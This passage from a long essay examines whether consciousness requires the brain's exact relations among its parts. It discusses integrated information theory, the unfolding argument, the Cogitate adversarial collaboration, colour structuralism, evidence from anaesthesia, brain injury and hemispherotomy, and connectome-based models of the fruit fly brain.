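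The list also gives the experience its character. Take three units in a row, a, b and c, with two-way links between neighbours. Splitting a from b, or splitting the whole row, cuts a link, but a and c have no direct link to cut. Six of the seven possible sets of units therefore contribute to the structure, and the set of a and c doesn't. Barrett and colleagues describe a proposal by Haun and Tononi that extends this to a large grid. The grid's connected patches overlap in the same way as the spots someone can pick out in their visual field, and Haun and Tononi suggest that this is why space looks extended. This close match doesn't show that a grid has any experience, since the patches of a tiled floor overlap in the same way.

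### What IIT implies about the brain's web

Integrated information theory (IIT) makes causal relations essential to consciousness, but it contradicts the claim that reproducing consciousness requires recreating the brain's exact relations. It implies that two units that copy each other have an extremely simple experience, even though they have hardly any of the brain's relations. IIT also doesn't require a particular material. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) states that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as people are.

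Arrangement does affect how much experience there is. Albantakis and colleagues compared networks of six units. In one, the units formed a ring and each copied the unit before it, and Φ was 7.65. In another, the units had different functions and many overlapping connections, and Φ was 6,747. Both networks were complexes, so both would have some experience.

IIT implies that many simple systems are conscious, which many people regard as a reason to reject it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in 2014 that a large enough lattice of simple logic gates could have a higher Φ than a human brain while doing nothing intelligent, and Tononi accepted that such a lattice could be conscious. Barrett and colleagues don't see a problem with simple matter having a trace of experience. IIT does exclude some things, such as Mallatt's example of a bag of marbles, whose parts don't interact. But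 someone who finds a conscious lattice absurd will not accept IIT as evidence against the necessity claim.

The theory sets a much stricter condition for reproducing human experience exactly. If an experience is identical to a cause-effect structure, a system can have exactly the same experience as a person only if it has exactly the same structure. This comes closest to justifying the idea that reproducing consciousness requires exact relations, but it applies only to reproducing a particular experience in full detail.

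Even then, the structure covers only the complex, not the wiring diagram of the whole brain. Albantakis and colleagues expect the complex to lie mainly towards the back of the cortex and to exclude the cerebellum. Its parts could be brain regions, groups of neurons, single neurons or something smaller, and their rule is to choose the level at which the complex is most integrated. This rule would give a defender of exact relations an independent reason for choosing a level, but nobody can apply it. Barrett and colleagues say that Φ isn't well defined for real physical systems and that nobody has computed it for one; researchers have measured only substitutes.

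Small models suggest how damage would affect experience. Albantakis and colleagues analysed a network of five units with 21 distinctions and a Φ of 10.79. Switching one unit off changed the structure but left all five units in the complex, because the unit could still have switched on. Disabling it so that it could never switch on reduced the complex to four units, with 14 distinctions and a Φ of 3.31. On this theory, losing one part can therefore change much of an experience without ending it. A small change could also have an abrupt effect. In another network, all six units were integrated, but four were slightly more integrated by themselves, so only those four formed the main complex. Slightly stronger links to the other two might have brought them into the complex.

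### A computer that does the same thing

In 2014, *Consciousness* argued that a computer simulating a human brain in detail would not be conscious, just as a computer simulating a giant star doesn't bend space around itself. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a system small enough to analyse completely.

In *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025) designed a simple computer with 117 units to simulate a target network of four units, which formed a single complex. Four registers held the states of the simulated units, other registers held the rule for updating them, and a shared component combined the two to work out the next state. They report that the computer needed eight updates for each step of the target but reproduced the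 target's sequence of states indefinitely.

The computer's causal structure was nothing like the target's. The computer as a whole had a φₛ of zero and broke up into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6. When the researchers switched to a target of four units that followed a different rule, the target's structure changed substantially, but the computer's fragments stayed simple and much the same. They think this would hold for a computer of any size with this design, because signals must pass through a few shared components. *AI and Consciousness* nevertheless describes IIT as implying that some current AI systems are slightly conscious. The two views are compatible if only fragments of the hardware have experiences, since none of those experiences would belong to the AI system as a whole.

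One could reply by grouping the hardware into larger parts, since the computer has a register for each unit of the target and the registers influence one another according to the right rule. Grouped this way, the computer might pass Kanai and Ma's test for matching organisation. IIT rules out this grouping because every larger part must itself be integrated, and Marshall and colleagues found that the computer's integrated parts don't correspond to the simulated units. Kanai and Ma challenge anyone who denies that a simulation is conscious to name the structure it lacks. Findlay and colleagues have done so, but their answer is convincing only to people who already accept IIT's account of which structure matters.

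The result doesn't cover *neuromorphic hardware*. *Duplicating the Brain* describes this as chips with physical "neurons" and "synapses" instead of a description of them stored in memory. The parts of such a chip can affect one another directly, so IIT leaves open whether it could be conscious. Marshall and colleagues propose programming a model of one to imitate a small target, then comparing their structures. The chip might have no significant structure, a rich one unrelated to the target, or one that resembles it. Nobody knows yet which is right, partly because a chip without the bottlenecks that kept the 117-unit computer from being integrated is also harder to analyse.

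### The unfolding argument

Doerig, Schurger, Hess and Herzog objected to IIT in *The Unfolding Argument* (2019) by asking how anyone could find out that two systems differ in consciousness if they behave identically.

Their argument depends on the fact that circuits without feedback can imitate circuits with it. For example, a lamp might switch on at the first press of a button, off at the second, and so on. One circuit could control it with a single unit that feeds back on itself, keeping its value until someone presses the button, then flipping it. A circuit without feedback could use a row of ten units that pass their values along, so together they hold the inputs from the last ten moments. A final unit lights the lamp if an odd number of those inputs were presses. The two circuits produce the same results for ten moments, apart from a difference in delay that an engineer could remove.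 After that the row begins to lose old presses, but an engineer can make it long enough for any experiment whose length is known in advance.

IIT treats these circuits very differently. McQueen and colleagues describe a single unit that feeds back on itself as the simplest conscious system in IIT 4.0. The row has no feedback, so its φₛ is zero. Doerig and colleagues generalise the point:

1. Scientists test theories of consciousness against what people report and do.
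2. For any network with feedback, there could be a network without feedback that gives the same outputs for the same inputs over any finite time.
3. The two networks would therefore give the same reports in every experiment.
4. IIT implies that one may be conscious while the other can't be.

They conclude that theories like IIT are either false or outside the scope of science. Albantakis and colleagues accept the second and fourth steps and use them to argue that what a system does is a poor guide to whether it is conscious.

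Mallatt replies that networks without feedback are so bulky, fragile and energy-intensive that natural selection would never produce one that could replace a brain. This is probably true, and it explains why brains are full of feedback. But the explanation would still hold if feedback made information processing efficient and had nothing to do with experience.

In a better reply, Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun object that the argument treats inputs and outputs as the only evidence, as behaviourists once did. Researchers can also look inside brains, and they know from their own experience what it is like to be awake, to dream or to see red. They can find out which causal structures go with these experiences in people, then apply the resulting theory to systems that can't be tested directly.

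Herzog, Schurger and Doerig answered in 2022 that first-person experience can't rescue IIT. If a researcher's brain had an unfolded twin without feedback, the twin would also insist that it sees red, cite its own experience as evidence and write the same papers in defence of IIT. If IIT is true, everything the twin writes about its experience is wrong, even though it reached its conclusions by responding to the same data in the same way as the researcher.

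This counter-reply shows that reports can't separate causal structure from function, because any experiment that changes people's reports has also changed how their brains function. It doesn't show that IIT is false, and someone who believes the twin is conscious can't confirm that by asking it either. The problem extends well beyond IIT. Kanai and Ma are functionalists, but they too think a system's internal mechanisms matter, so they can't treat identical reports as proof of identical experience. Fine-grained functionalism has the same problem, and so does the necessity claim, since a device with different internal relations could give all the same answers as a person.

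### A contest between two theories

Researchers can still use reports to test what IIT implies about ordinary human brains. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published the results of an *adversarial collaboration*, in which supporters of IIT and of global neuronal workspace theory agreed in advance on experiments and on which results would count against each theory. Researchers without a stake in either theory ran the experiments.

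The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and pressed a button when they saw particular target images. The researchers used fMRI with 120 participants, recorded magnetic fields from the brains of 102, and recorded from electrodes already implanted for medical reasons in the other 34, who were patients. fMRI shows where activity occurs, and the other two methods show when.

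| Question | Prediction of IIT | Prediction of workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is information about what someone sees? | Mainly the back of the cortex | Also the prefrontal cortex | Both areas carried information about the type of image, but the prefrontal cortex carried little about some other features, such as which way a face was turned |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the image | Brief bursts in the prefrontal cortex when the image appears and disappears | Some areas at the back stayed active for as long as the image lasted, but the second prefrontal burst was mostly missing |
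| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts | The prefrontal cortex and visual areas, briefly | No lasting synchrony at the back, and some synchrony between frontal and early visual areas |

The missing synchrony is a serious failure for IIT because the theory ties experience to interactions among parts, not just to activity in the right place. The result isn't decisive, because surgeons place electrodes where patients need them and some visual areas had few. The missing second burst is at least as big a problem for workspace theory, which requires some event in the workspace when a person goes from seeing an image to seeing a blank screen.

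The experiment was better at testing where and when the brain handles visible images than at testing what makes it conscious. Participants could see every image clearly, so the researchers never compared seen images with unseen ones. They also didn't measure Φ. Since every participant had an ordinary human brain, no result could have shown whether a different set of relations would also be conscious.

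The Cogitate results have not clearly confirmed or refuted IIT. When Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence in April 2026, they still gave most prominence to older studies using the perturbational complexity index, which measures how widespread and varied the brain's response to a magnetic pulse is. They think those results fit weaker versions of IIT just as well and arguably fit workspace theory too. A test involving silent neurons would better distinguish IIT from its rivals, because IIT implies that disabling a neuron can change an experience even if the neuron wasn't firing, whereas theories based only on activity imply that it can't. Marshall and colleagues also mention a second adversarial collaboration, Intrepid.

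### Similarities among experiences

The philosopher Holger Lyre defends neurophenomenal structuralism, in which the "relations" are similarities and differences between experiences. On this view, an experience of orange is what it is because it resembles red more than blue, lies between red and yellow, and so on for every other colour. A complete list of these relations would fully describe what orange looks like. In *A Structural Constraint on Neural Correlates of Consciousness* (2021), Fink, Kob and Lyre infer that the brain activity behind a set of experiences must have a matching structure. If two colours look alike, the corresponding patterns of activity should be alike in the relevant way.

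The structural constraint can help researchers choose between brain areas. In 2009 Brouwer and Heeger used fMRI to record responses to different colours. They could tell which colour someone was seeing from activity in either the primary visual cortex or V4, a later visual area, but of the two, only V4 had activity patterns arranged like the colours people perceive. The constraint therefore makes V4 the better candidate for the neural basis of colour experience.

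In these theories, the relations that matter are between patterns of activity, not between brain regions. Suppose a region contains two groups of neurons, whose activity levels are 9 and 1 for red, 7 and 3 for orange, and 1 and 9 for blue. If each pattern is plotted as a point on a graph, the distance between two patterns is the straight-line distance between their points. Suppose another system has only one group, with activity levels of 1 for red, 2 for orange and 5 for blue.

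| Colours | Distance with two groups | Distance with one group |
|---|---|---|
| Red and orange | 2.8 | 1 |
| Orange and blue | 8.5 | 3 |
| Red and blue | 11.3 | 4 |

The proportions are the same in both systems, at 1 to 3 to 4, although one system has two parts and the other has one. Neither system has a red part connected to an orange part. Colours vary in hue, brightness and vividness, so a single group of neurons wouldn't be enough for the full range, but many different arrangements of neurons could preserve the same similarities. Structuralism therefore gives no reason to think that colour experience requires the exact relations among the brain's regions.

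One objection is that the same relations might fit more than one experience. If swapping red with green and blue with yellow left every similarity unchanged, two people's experiences could have the same structure even though one saw red where the other saw green. Structuralists can answer that human colour experience is asymmetrical. For example, the most vivid yellows are light and the most vivid blues are dark, so swapping them would change the structure. This answer works for colour, but some simpler kinds of experience might be symmetrical enough for a swap.

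Structuralism also doesn't explain why there is any experience at all. A digital photograph stores colours as numbers, and its codes for red and orange can be closer together than its codes for red and blue, but hardly anyone thinks the file experiences colour. Matching the similarities among a person's colour experiences can make a system's red like that person's red only if the system already has experiences.

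The view is most demanding when the goal is to reproduce a single experience exactly, such as the look of oxblood red. If that look depends on its relations to every other colour, a system that saw only oxblood and white could not have it. The strict view also implies that blue looks at least slightly different to people with red-green colour blindness, because they have fewer colours for it to resemble or differ from. A structuralist who finds that too strong could say that only relations to nearby colours matter, but would then have to specify how near a colour must be to count.

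## Wiring intact, consciousness lost

An injection of the anaesthetic propofol can make someone unconscious in about a minute. The drug doesn't cut fibres or kill neurons, and the person wakes up with the same memories and skills. People also stop having experiences in deep, dreamless sleep and later start again. Aru and colleagues point out that the structure of the thalamocortical system doesn't change in either case. A few synapses may grow or shrink, but not enough to explain the loss and return of consciousness.

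Anatomical connections are therefore not sufficient for consciousness, though the exact relations among regions could still be necessary. An anaesthetised brain keeps its wiring but feels nothing, so the relations that make the difference must include some that the drug changes, such as how strongly regions influence each other. Anaesthesia is useful for finding them because researchers can compare the same brain awake and anaesthetised, which removes the differences between individuals and species.

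### Fewer patterns, closer to the wiring

Barttfeld, Uhrig and colleagues (2015), in *Signature of consciousness in the dynamics of resting-state brain activity*, used fMRI to scan three macaques when they were awake and under moderate and deep propofol sedation. Many long-range correlations between regions persisted under sedation when averaged over a 20-minute scan. The researchers suspected that averaging hid something, so they divided each scan into short, overlapping windows and calculated the correlations among 82 regions of cortex in each. They then used a computer to sort the results into seven recurring patterns, which they ranked by how closely they resembled a map of the macaque's anatomical connections, with 7 the closest.

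| | Awake | Moderate sedation | Deep sedation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of windows in the pattern closest to the anatomy | 16% | 41% | 48% |
| Average rank of the patterns that occurred | 4.25 | 5.20 | 5.73 |
| Variation in how common the patterns were that their likeness to the anatomy accounted for | 0.1% | 93% | 87% |

The seven patterns occurred fairly evenly in the awake monkeys. If they had been equally common, each would have filled 14% of the windows and the average rank would have been 4. Under sedation, the two patterns least like the anatomy never occurred. Sedation also removed most of the negative correlations, in which activity in one region falls as activity in another rises.

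The figures of 93% and 87% are less precise than they look, because each comes from only seven patterns in three animals. But the effect was large, and the results hardly changed when the researchers allowed for delays of up to 4.8 seconds between regions, so it wasn't just normal activity slowed down.

Barttfeld and colleagues explain the result with computer simulations in which the strength of the coupling between regions determines how many stable patterns a network has. Two regions are enough to show how this works. Let x and y be their activity above or below a baseline, and let g be how strongly each influences the other. Suppose they settle where

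> x = tanh(g·y) and y = tanh(g·x),

where tanh is a function that rises from −1 to 1 and flattens out at both ends. If g is 0.5, the only solution is for both regions to stay at the baseline. If g is 2, the slightest disturbance pushes them away from the baseline, and they settle with both at about 0.96 or both at about −0.96. An anatomical map would show the same two links in each case, but the weakly coupled pair has one stable pattern and the strongly coupled pair has two.

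### The same patterns in patients

Demertzi, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2019), in *Human consciousness is supported by dynamic complex patterns of brain signal*, looked for similar changes in people with severe brain injuries. They studied 47 healthy people and 112 patients from Liège, Paris, New York and London, Ontario. Some patients were in a vegetative state and made only reflex movements. Others were *minimally conscious*, meaning they showed some signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes, but couldn't communicate.

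The main analysis included all the healthy people and 78 patients who had received no anaesthetic. For each moment of the scan, the researchers measured whether the slow rises and falls in 42 brain regions were in step. They found four recurring patterns. The most complex pattern combined positive and negative coordination between distant regions and was the least like the anatomical map. It was most common in healthy people and least common in vegetative patients. A pattern with little coordination between regions was the most like the map, and vegetative patients spent the most time in it.

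For each person, the researchers fitted a line relating how often each pattern occurred to how closely it resembled the anatomy. The typical slope was 0.34 in healthy people, 0.94 in minimally conscious patients and 1.5 in vegetative patients. A steeper slope means the brain spends more time in patterns that follow the anatomical connections.

These patients' wiring was not intact, and the anatomical map came from separate scans, so some of the difference could reflect damaged connections. A further group of 23 patients under propofol helps with this problem. The complex pattern became uncommon in all of them, and the differences between diagnoses disappeared. Another check used eleven other patients who did not respond to commands at the bedside. Five of them could respond inside a scanner by imagining an activity when asked, and those five spent less time in the low-coordination pattern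 than the other six.

Responsiveness is a serious rival explanation. *A systematic investigation of the association between network dynamics* objects that the conscious groups could also do more, and that the five patients who passed the imagery test must have had considerable mental abilities left. The patterns might therefore track the ability to carry out tasks rather than experience. Studies of sleep and anaesthesia have the same problem, since people usually stop responding when they lose consciousness.

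Researchers also disagree about which feature of the patterns matters. *Dynamic Patterns of Global Brain Communication Differentiate Conscious From Unconscious Patients* reports that awake people switched between patterns from 0 to 13 times during a scan, which covered the whole range found in the unconscious groups. The number of switches was therefore a poor guide to whether someone was conscious. Whether a brain could reach certain patterns at all was more informative.

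Even the more informative patterns aren't tied to consciousness from moment to moment. Demertzi and colleagues found that healthy people sometimes entered the low-coordination pattern while awake, and that the complex pattern occasionally appeared in vegetative patients. They looked for signs that the healthy people had briefly fallen asleep and found none. They suggest that these people's minds may have gone blank. Since fMRI measures changes over seconds, it can't show what happens within a single brief experience.

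In both studies, activity followed the anatomical connections most closely when consciousness was absent or reduced. Conscious brains still depend on those connections, but their activity forms a variety of patterns, many of which look quite unlike the wiring.

### The perturbational complexity index

All these scans measured functional connectivity, not causal connectivity. Casali (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, introduced a measure of the brain's causal interactions called the *perturbational complexity index*, or PCI:

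1. A coil held against the head delivers a magnetic pulse, which activates a small area of cortex.
2. Sixty electrodes on the scalp record the electrical response over the next 300 milliseconds, and the researchers average the results of many pulses.
3. A computer estimates where in the cortex the response came from. It makes a table with a row for each place and a column for each moment, entering 1 where the pulse had a significant effect and 0 elsewhere.
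4. A compression program measures how much information it takes to describe the table.
5. The researchers adjust the result for the proportion of 1s, so that a response doesn't score highly just because there is a lot of it.

Compression works by replacing repetition with instructions to copy. Suppose four areas respond to a pulse in the same way, with 1100. Read row by row, the table is 1100110011001100. A simple program can build this sequence in pieces, each of which copies earlier digits for as long as possible and then adds one new digit:

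> 1 | 10 | 01 | 10011001100

The last piece needs no new digit, because it just keeps copying the digit four places back. A hundred more areas with the same response would still take only four pieces. Now suppose the areas respond differently, with 1100, 1010, 0001 and 0111. This table also has eight 1s, but it takes six pieces:

> 1 | 10 | 01 | 0100 | 001011 | 1

The count would usually keep rising if more areas responded differently from one another. PCI is therefore low if the response stays near the coil, which leaves most of the table empty, or if it spreads everywhere but every area responds in the same way. In one healthy person, PCI was 0.51 when awake. In deep sleep, the same pulse produced a brief local response and a PCI of 0.21. A stronger pulse produced a large wave across the cortex, but many areas responded alike, so PCI rose only to 0.23.

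| Condition | Range of PCI |
|---|---|
| Healthy and awake | 0.44–0.67 |
| Healthy, in non-REM sleep | 0.18–0.28 |
| Healthy, unconscious under midazolam, propofol or xenon | 0.12–0.31 |
| Vegetative state | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious | 0.32–0.49 |
| Locked-in syndrome (conscious, but able to communicate only with the eyes) | 0.51–0.62 |

Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, tested the index on 150 healthy people and brain-injured patients who could report whether they had been conscious. A cutoff separated the conscious and unconscious conditions without error. Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, give this cutoff as 0.31.

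The accuracy was perfect partly because the researchers chose the cutoff that best divided these same 150 people. In a harder test on new patients, the cutoff classified 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients as conscious. Sinitsyn and colleagues repeated the test in Moscow and got 11 out of 12.

PCI also does better at separating consciousness from responsiveness. The conscious conditions in the validation study included dreaming and ketamine anaesthesia. People in these states don't respond to their surroundings but can report experiences afterwards, and they scored above the cutoff. If the index measured only whether someone could respond, they should have scored like people in dreamless sleep.

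The hardest cases are vegetative patients with high scores. Casarotto and colleagues found nine among 43 vegetative patients, and the Moscow team found four among 11. These patients may be conscious and unable to show it, or the test may be wrong about them. Of the three high scorers the Moscow team had results for six months later, one had become minimally conscious and two hadn't improved, which is too little evidence to decide between these explanations.

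PCI, the best-tested measure of consciousness in unresponsive people, measures how rich the brain's causal interactions are, not whether they follow a particular pattern. Casali's team stimulated five areas of cortex, and the choice of area made no significant difference to the score, even though a pulse that starts in a different place must take a different route. Two people could have the same score even if their brain areas responded in completely different orders. A brain whose relations had been thoroughly rearranged might still score above the 0.31 cutoff. That wouldn't prove it was conscious, because the cutoff comes from ordinary human brains.

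### Stimulating the thalamus

Anaesthetics act all over the brain, so comparing people with and without a drug can't show which of the changed relations matter. More specific interventions can help identify them. Coppola cites three independent studies in which researchers electrically stimulated the thalamus of anaesthetised monkeys. The cortex became active in ways typical of wakefulness, and the animals showed signs of waking, such as moving and following things with their eyes.

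*Deep brain stimulation of the thalamus restores signatures of consciousness* describes an experiment of this kind in macaques under propofol. The researchers tested whether stimulation restored the varied patterns of coordination that Barttfeld and colleagues had seen in awake monkeys. They also played sequences of tones that occasionally broke a longer-term rule. In awake monkeys, a violation activates a widespread network in the cortex, but under anaesthesia this response is disorganised or absent. Stimulating the central thalamus restored both the varied patterns and a broad response to violations, even though the monkeys were still receiving propofol. Stimulating the ventrolateral thalamus, which is more involved in movement, did not have these effects.

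This is good evidence that signals from the central thalamus help the cortex work as it does during wakefulness. It's weaker evidence about experience, because the monkeys couldn't report any. Coppola notes that the three studies he reviews don't discuss how much of the animals' behaviour reflected awareness rather than mere physiological arousal.

*Local orchestration of distributed functional patterns supporting loss and restoration of consciousness* compares awake macaques with macaques under propofol, sevoflurane and ketamine, and looks for changes common to all three drugs. But the study that validated the perturbational complexity index (PCI) in humans counted ketamine anaesthesia as a conscious state. If monkeys also have experiences under ketamine, a change common to all three drugs may be a sign of unresponsiveness rather than unconsciousness.

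If stimulation did restore experience, it did so without restoring the thalamus's normal signals, because an electrode delivers regular pulses to whatever tissue is nearby. Recovery would suggest that the cortex needs some input of roughly the right kind but can tolerate a large departure from the usual relations among brain regions.

### Cortex cut off from the rest of the brain

Surgeons treating severe epilepsy sometimes disconnect one hemisphere and leave it in the skull, with its blood supply intact. The operation, called a *hemispherotomy*, stops seizures from spreading. The disconnected cortex stays alive and keeps most of its internal wiring, but it has no normal way to exchange signals with the rest of the brain.

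Michele Colombo and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex of awake humans*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of ten awake children before and after this operation. After surgery, the disconnected cortex produced strong slow waves, at fewer than two cycles a second, and its activity resembled deep sleep. The other hemisphere's activity looked normal for someone awake. The slow waves were still there years later.

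The operation cut the two hemispheres off from each other, but only one also lost its links with the thalamus and brainstem. The hemisphere that kept those links stayed awake, so losing contact with the other hemisphere can't be enough to produce the slow waves. Losing input from the thalamus and brainstem is a more likely cause, although epilepsy had often damaged the disconnected hemisphere before the operation.

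The disconnected cortex's slow waves make it more likely that it is unconscious, but they are not a perfect sign, since people woken from non-REM sleep sometimes say they were dreaming. The child's calm behaviour is no evidence either way, because the disconnected cortex can't control speech or movement and so couldn't report any experiences it had. The child, speaking from the other hemisphere, would know nothing about them. A magnetic pulse could show how complex the isolated cortex's responses are, but researchers validated the complexity cutoff for consciousness on people who could report their experiences, and nobody has ever had a report from a disconnected hemisphere.

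The same operation shows that a connection can matter to one part of the brain and not to another. The child remains conscious without any contribution from the disconnected hemisphere, as do people who have had a hemisphere removed. But the disconnected hemisphere seems to need its lost connections even to be awake.

### From some relations to all of them

The evidence that human consciousness needs particular relations among brain regions is strongest for those between the cortex and deeper structures, especially the thalamus and brainstem. Brainstem injuries can cause coma, and cortex cut off from these structures looks permanently asleep. The deeper structures may still only enable experience without being part of its basis.

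Long-range cortical relations probably matter too, because when people lose consciousness, a magnetic pulse no longer triggers varied responses that spread across the cortex. But an anaesthetic also changes many other things, including the coupling inside single neurons, which is decisive according to dendritic integration theory.

Neither finding implies that these relations have to be exact. Healthy people scored between 0.44 and 0.67 on PCI when awake. Casali's team also gave six people a lower dose of propofol, and their scores fell to between 0.34 and 0.42. Their brains' causal interactions had changed considerably, but they could still respond when someone called their name loudly or shook them gently. Coffee, a milder example, changes how neurons all over the brain respond to adenosine without making people lose consciousness.

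A requirement for human brains also needn't apply to every system. The subjects in these experiments were all humans or macaques, whose cortex develops together with a thalamus and comes to depend on it. The results therefore don't show whether an octopus or a machine could have experiences without a thalamus.

Evidence from sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury fits well with the more general requirement that the parts of a conscious system influence one another widely and in varied ways. But many different networks could meet this requirement.

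## What wiring maps and brain emulations have shown

Experimenters can change only a few relations at a time in a living brain, and most changes to a human brain would be unethical. If researchers had a computer model that worked as a brain does, they could rewire it however they liked and see which abilities it kept. To build one, they need a map of the brain's wiring and a way to work out the brain's activity from the map.

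### What researchers have mapped

In late 2026, complete maps of a brain's synapses exist only for very small animals.

| Animal | What the map covers | State of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | The whole nervous system, about 300 neurons | Complete, with separate maps from about ten individuals |
| Female fruit fly | The brain, 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synapses | Complete |
| Male fruit fly | The brain and nerve cord, over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections | Complete (September 2026) |
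| Larval zebrafish | The whole brain | Several brains imaged, with checking under way |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, with some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses | Only a small fraction of the neurons checked |
| Human | About one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, 0.00007% of the brain, with some 16,000 identified cells | 104 neurons fully checked |

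The male fly's map has more neurons than any other so far. It also includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so researchers can follow signals from the eyes and antennae to the neurons that move the legs. The first female map covered only the brain, but Januszewski and Jain report that a map of a female's brain and nerve cord was recently released. They also describe a preliminary zebrafish dataset that combines wiring and recorded activity from the same fish. Such datasets are rare, and they matter because individuals are wired differently.

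Mapping has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron at today's prices, and that recent zebrafish work costs about $100 per neuron. Even at $100 each, mapping the human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion, and the large, heavily branched neurons of mammals are harder to trace than a young fish's. Images of a whole human brain sharp enough to show synapses would fill at least two trillion gigabytes. The best compression reported could reduce that to about 16 billion gigabytes.

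### What the maps leave out

Even a perfect map of synapses would not always show whether a connection excites or inhibits the next cell. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a worm neuron called AFD, which has the machinery to inhibit its partner by releasing glutamate but excites it by releasing a peptide. Some neurons in mammals release both an excitatory and an inhibitory transmitter, so knowing what a cell releases isn't always enough to tell either.

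A map also gives little information about timing, and it records the wiring at only one moment, though learning will change it. Chemicals such as dopamine can strengthen some connections and effectively switch off others, so the same wiring can work as several different circuits. Maps also lack the exact strength of each connection and the signals that bypass synapses. Some maps of the worm include gap junctions, through which electrical current passes directly between cells, but the models of the fly brain described below do not.

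These omissions might not matter much. Researchers can test this by building a model from the wiring alone and comparing its activity with a real animal's.

### Predicting how a fly feeds and grooms

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons from the female fly's brain. They treated every neuron as the same simple device, which adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge, and fires when its voltage gets high enough. Let V be a neuron's voltage above its resting level, in millivolts, and let g be the input it is currently receiving. With time in milliseconds, they change at the rates

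> dV/dt = (g − V)/20 and dg/dt = −g/5.

When an upstream neuron fires, the downstream neuron's g rises by 0.275 for each excitatory synapse between the two cells, or falls by 0.275 for each inhibitory one. The downstream neuron fires when its V reaches 7, and then V returns to zero. The researchers took the other settings from earlier work on flies, so 0.275 was the only number they were free to choose.

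In these equations, a single incoming spike makes V peak after about nine milliseconds, at 0.16 times the initial jump in g. The spike would therefore have to arrive through about 162 synapses to make a resting neuron fire. Most connections have far fewer synapses, so a neuron in the model usually fires only when many input spikes arrive close together. Which neurons fire depends on how the connections converge, and is hard to tell just by looking at the map.

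The team then stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons. This activated MN9, a motor neuron that helps a fly extend its proboscis to eat. MN9 fired more strongly on the side opposite the sugar, which fits the way real flies bend the proboscis towards food. Experiments had already identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger this movement. All ten responded in the model, and eight could make MN9 fire.

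In a larger test, the researchers used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies. The model had predicted that 11 types would cause the movement, and ten of them did. It had predicted that the other 95 would not, but four of them did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. Someone who predicted that none would cause the movement would have been right about 92, or 87%, so the model's overall accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. Getting ten of eleven positive predictions right by luck would be much harder.

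The model also predicted a difference that the wiring diagram alone would not suggest. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect to the same cell in the grooming circuit, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. In the model, the first group activated the cell strongly and the second hardly at all. Recordings from real flies showed the same difference. The model suggests that the second group also excites three inhibitory neurons, which cancel its effect, though nobody had yet tested this explanation in flies.

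Shiu and colleagues tested 164 predictions and found that 91% agreed with experiments. Without the screen of 106 cell types, in which most of the correct answers were "no", the figure is 84%. One cell type the model got wrong probably works by releasing a neuropeptide, which the model doesn't include. Another seems to act by inhibiting an inhibitory neuron. No neuron in the model fires without input, so there was no ongoing inhibition for that cell to remove.

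In another test, which bears directly on whether the exact relations matter, the researchers randomly shuffled the connection strengths while keeping the same overall mix of strong and weak connections. Sugar made MN9 fire in every simulation with the real wiring, but in one out of 100 with shuffled wiring.

The fly's wiring clearly matters for feeding, but the test doesn't show that only this wiring would work. Shuffling the words of a sentence nearly always ruins it, even though many other sentences could say the same thing. Similarly, a great many versions of the lobster circuit worked, although most failed.

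### The same wiring with different settings

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modeled the part of the fly's brain that detects motion, using 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They fixed the connections according to the map but left 734 properties open, such as how quickly each type of neuron responds and how strong a single synapse is between each pair of types. They set these properties without any recordings of neural activity, by training the model until it was good at judging how things move in video clips.

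The researchers repeated the training to produce 50 models and compared the ten best with the results of 26 earlier studies. Some neurons in the fly's visual system respond mainly when a spot gets brighter, others when it gets darker. Experiments had established this preference for 32 cell types, and the typical response of the ten models matched it for all 32. The models also correctly identified the two families of neurons, T4 and T5, known to detect the direction of movement.

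Accurate predictions required both the real wiring and training. Models with the real wiring but random settings predicted which cells preferred light or dark, but not which direction of movement they preferred. Trained models that specified which cell types were connected, but not which individual cells, predicted activity poorly.

All 50 models had the same wiring, but they didn't all work in the same way. One subtype of T4 neuron, which responds to upward movement in real flies, did the same in one group of models, but it responded to downward movement in a second group and had no preferred direction in a third. The groups' average errors on the motion task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the first two performed almost equally well even though the neuron responded to opposite directions. Two cell types that feed into it had also swapped their preferences for light and dark.

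The models had identical connections, but their neurons influenced one another differently. This is a problem for anyone who defines the brain's web of relations by its anatomy. Defining it by causal relations instead raises another problem, because the models differed in those and still detected motion almost equally well.

The model is also a rare example of finding the right level of detail by experiment. Merging the four subtypes of T4 into one type, and doing the same for T5, did not make the predictions worse. Merging all the cell types into three groups (37 excitatory types, 22 inhibitory types and the remaining mixed types) made the predictions about as bad as those of models with random settings. The right level of detail for this task is therefore somewhere between single cell types and the broadest classes of neuron. It could be different for another task, and nobody knows what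 it is for consciousness.

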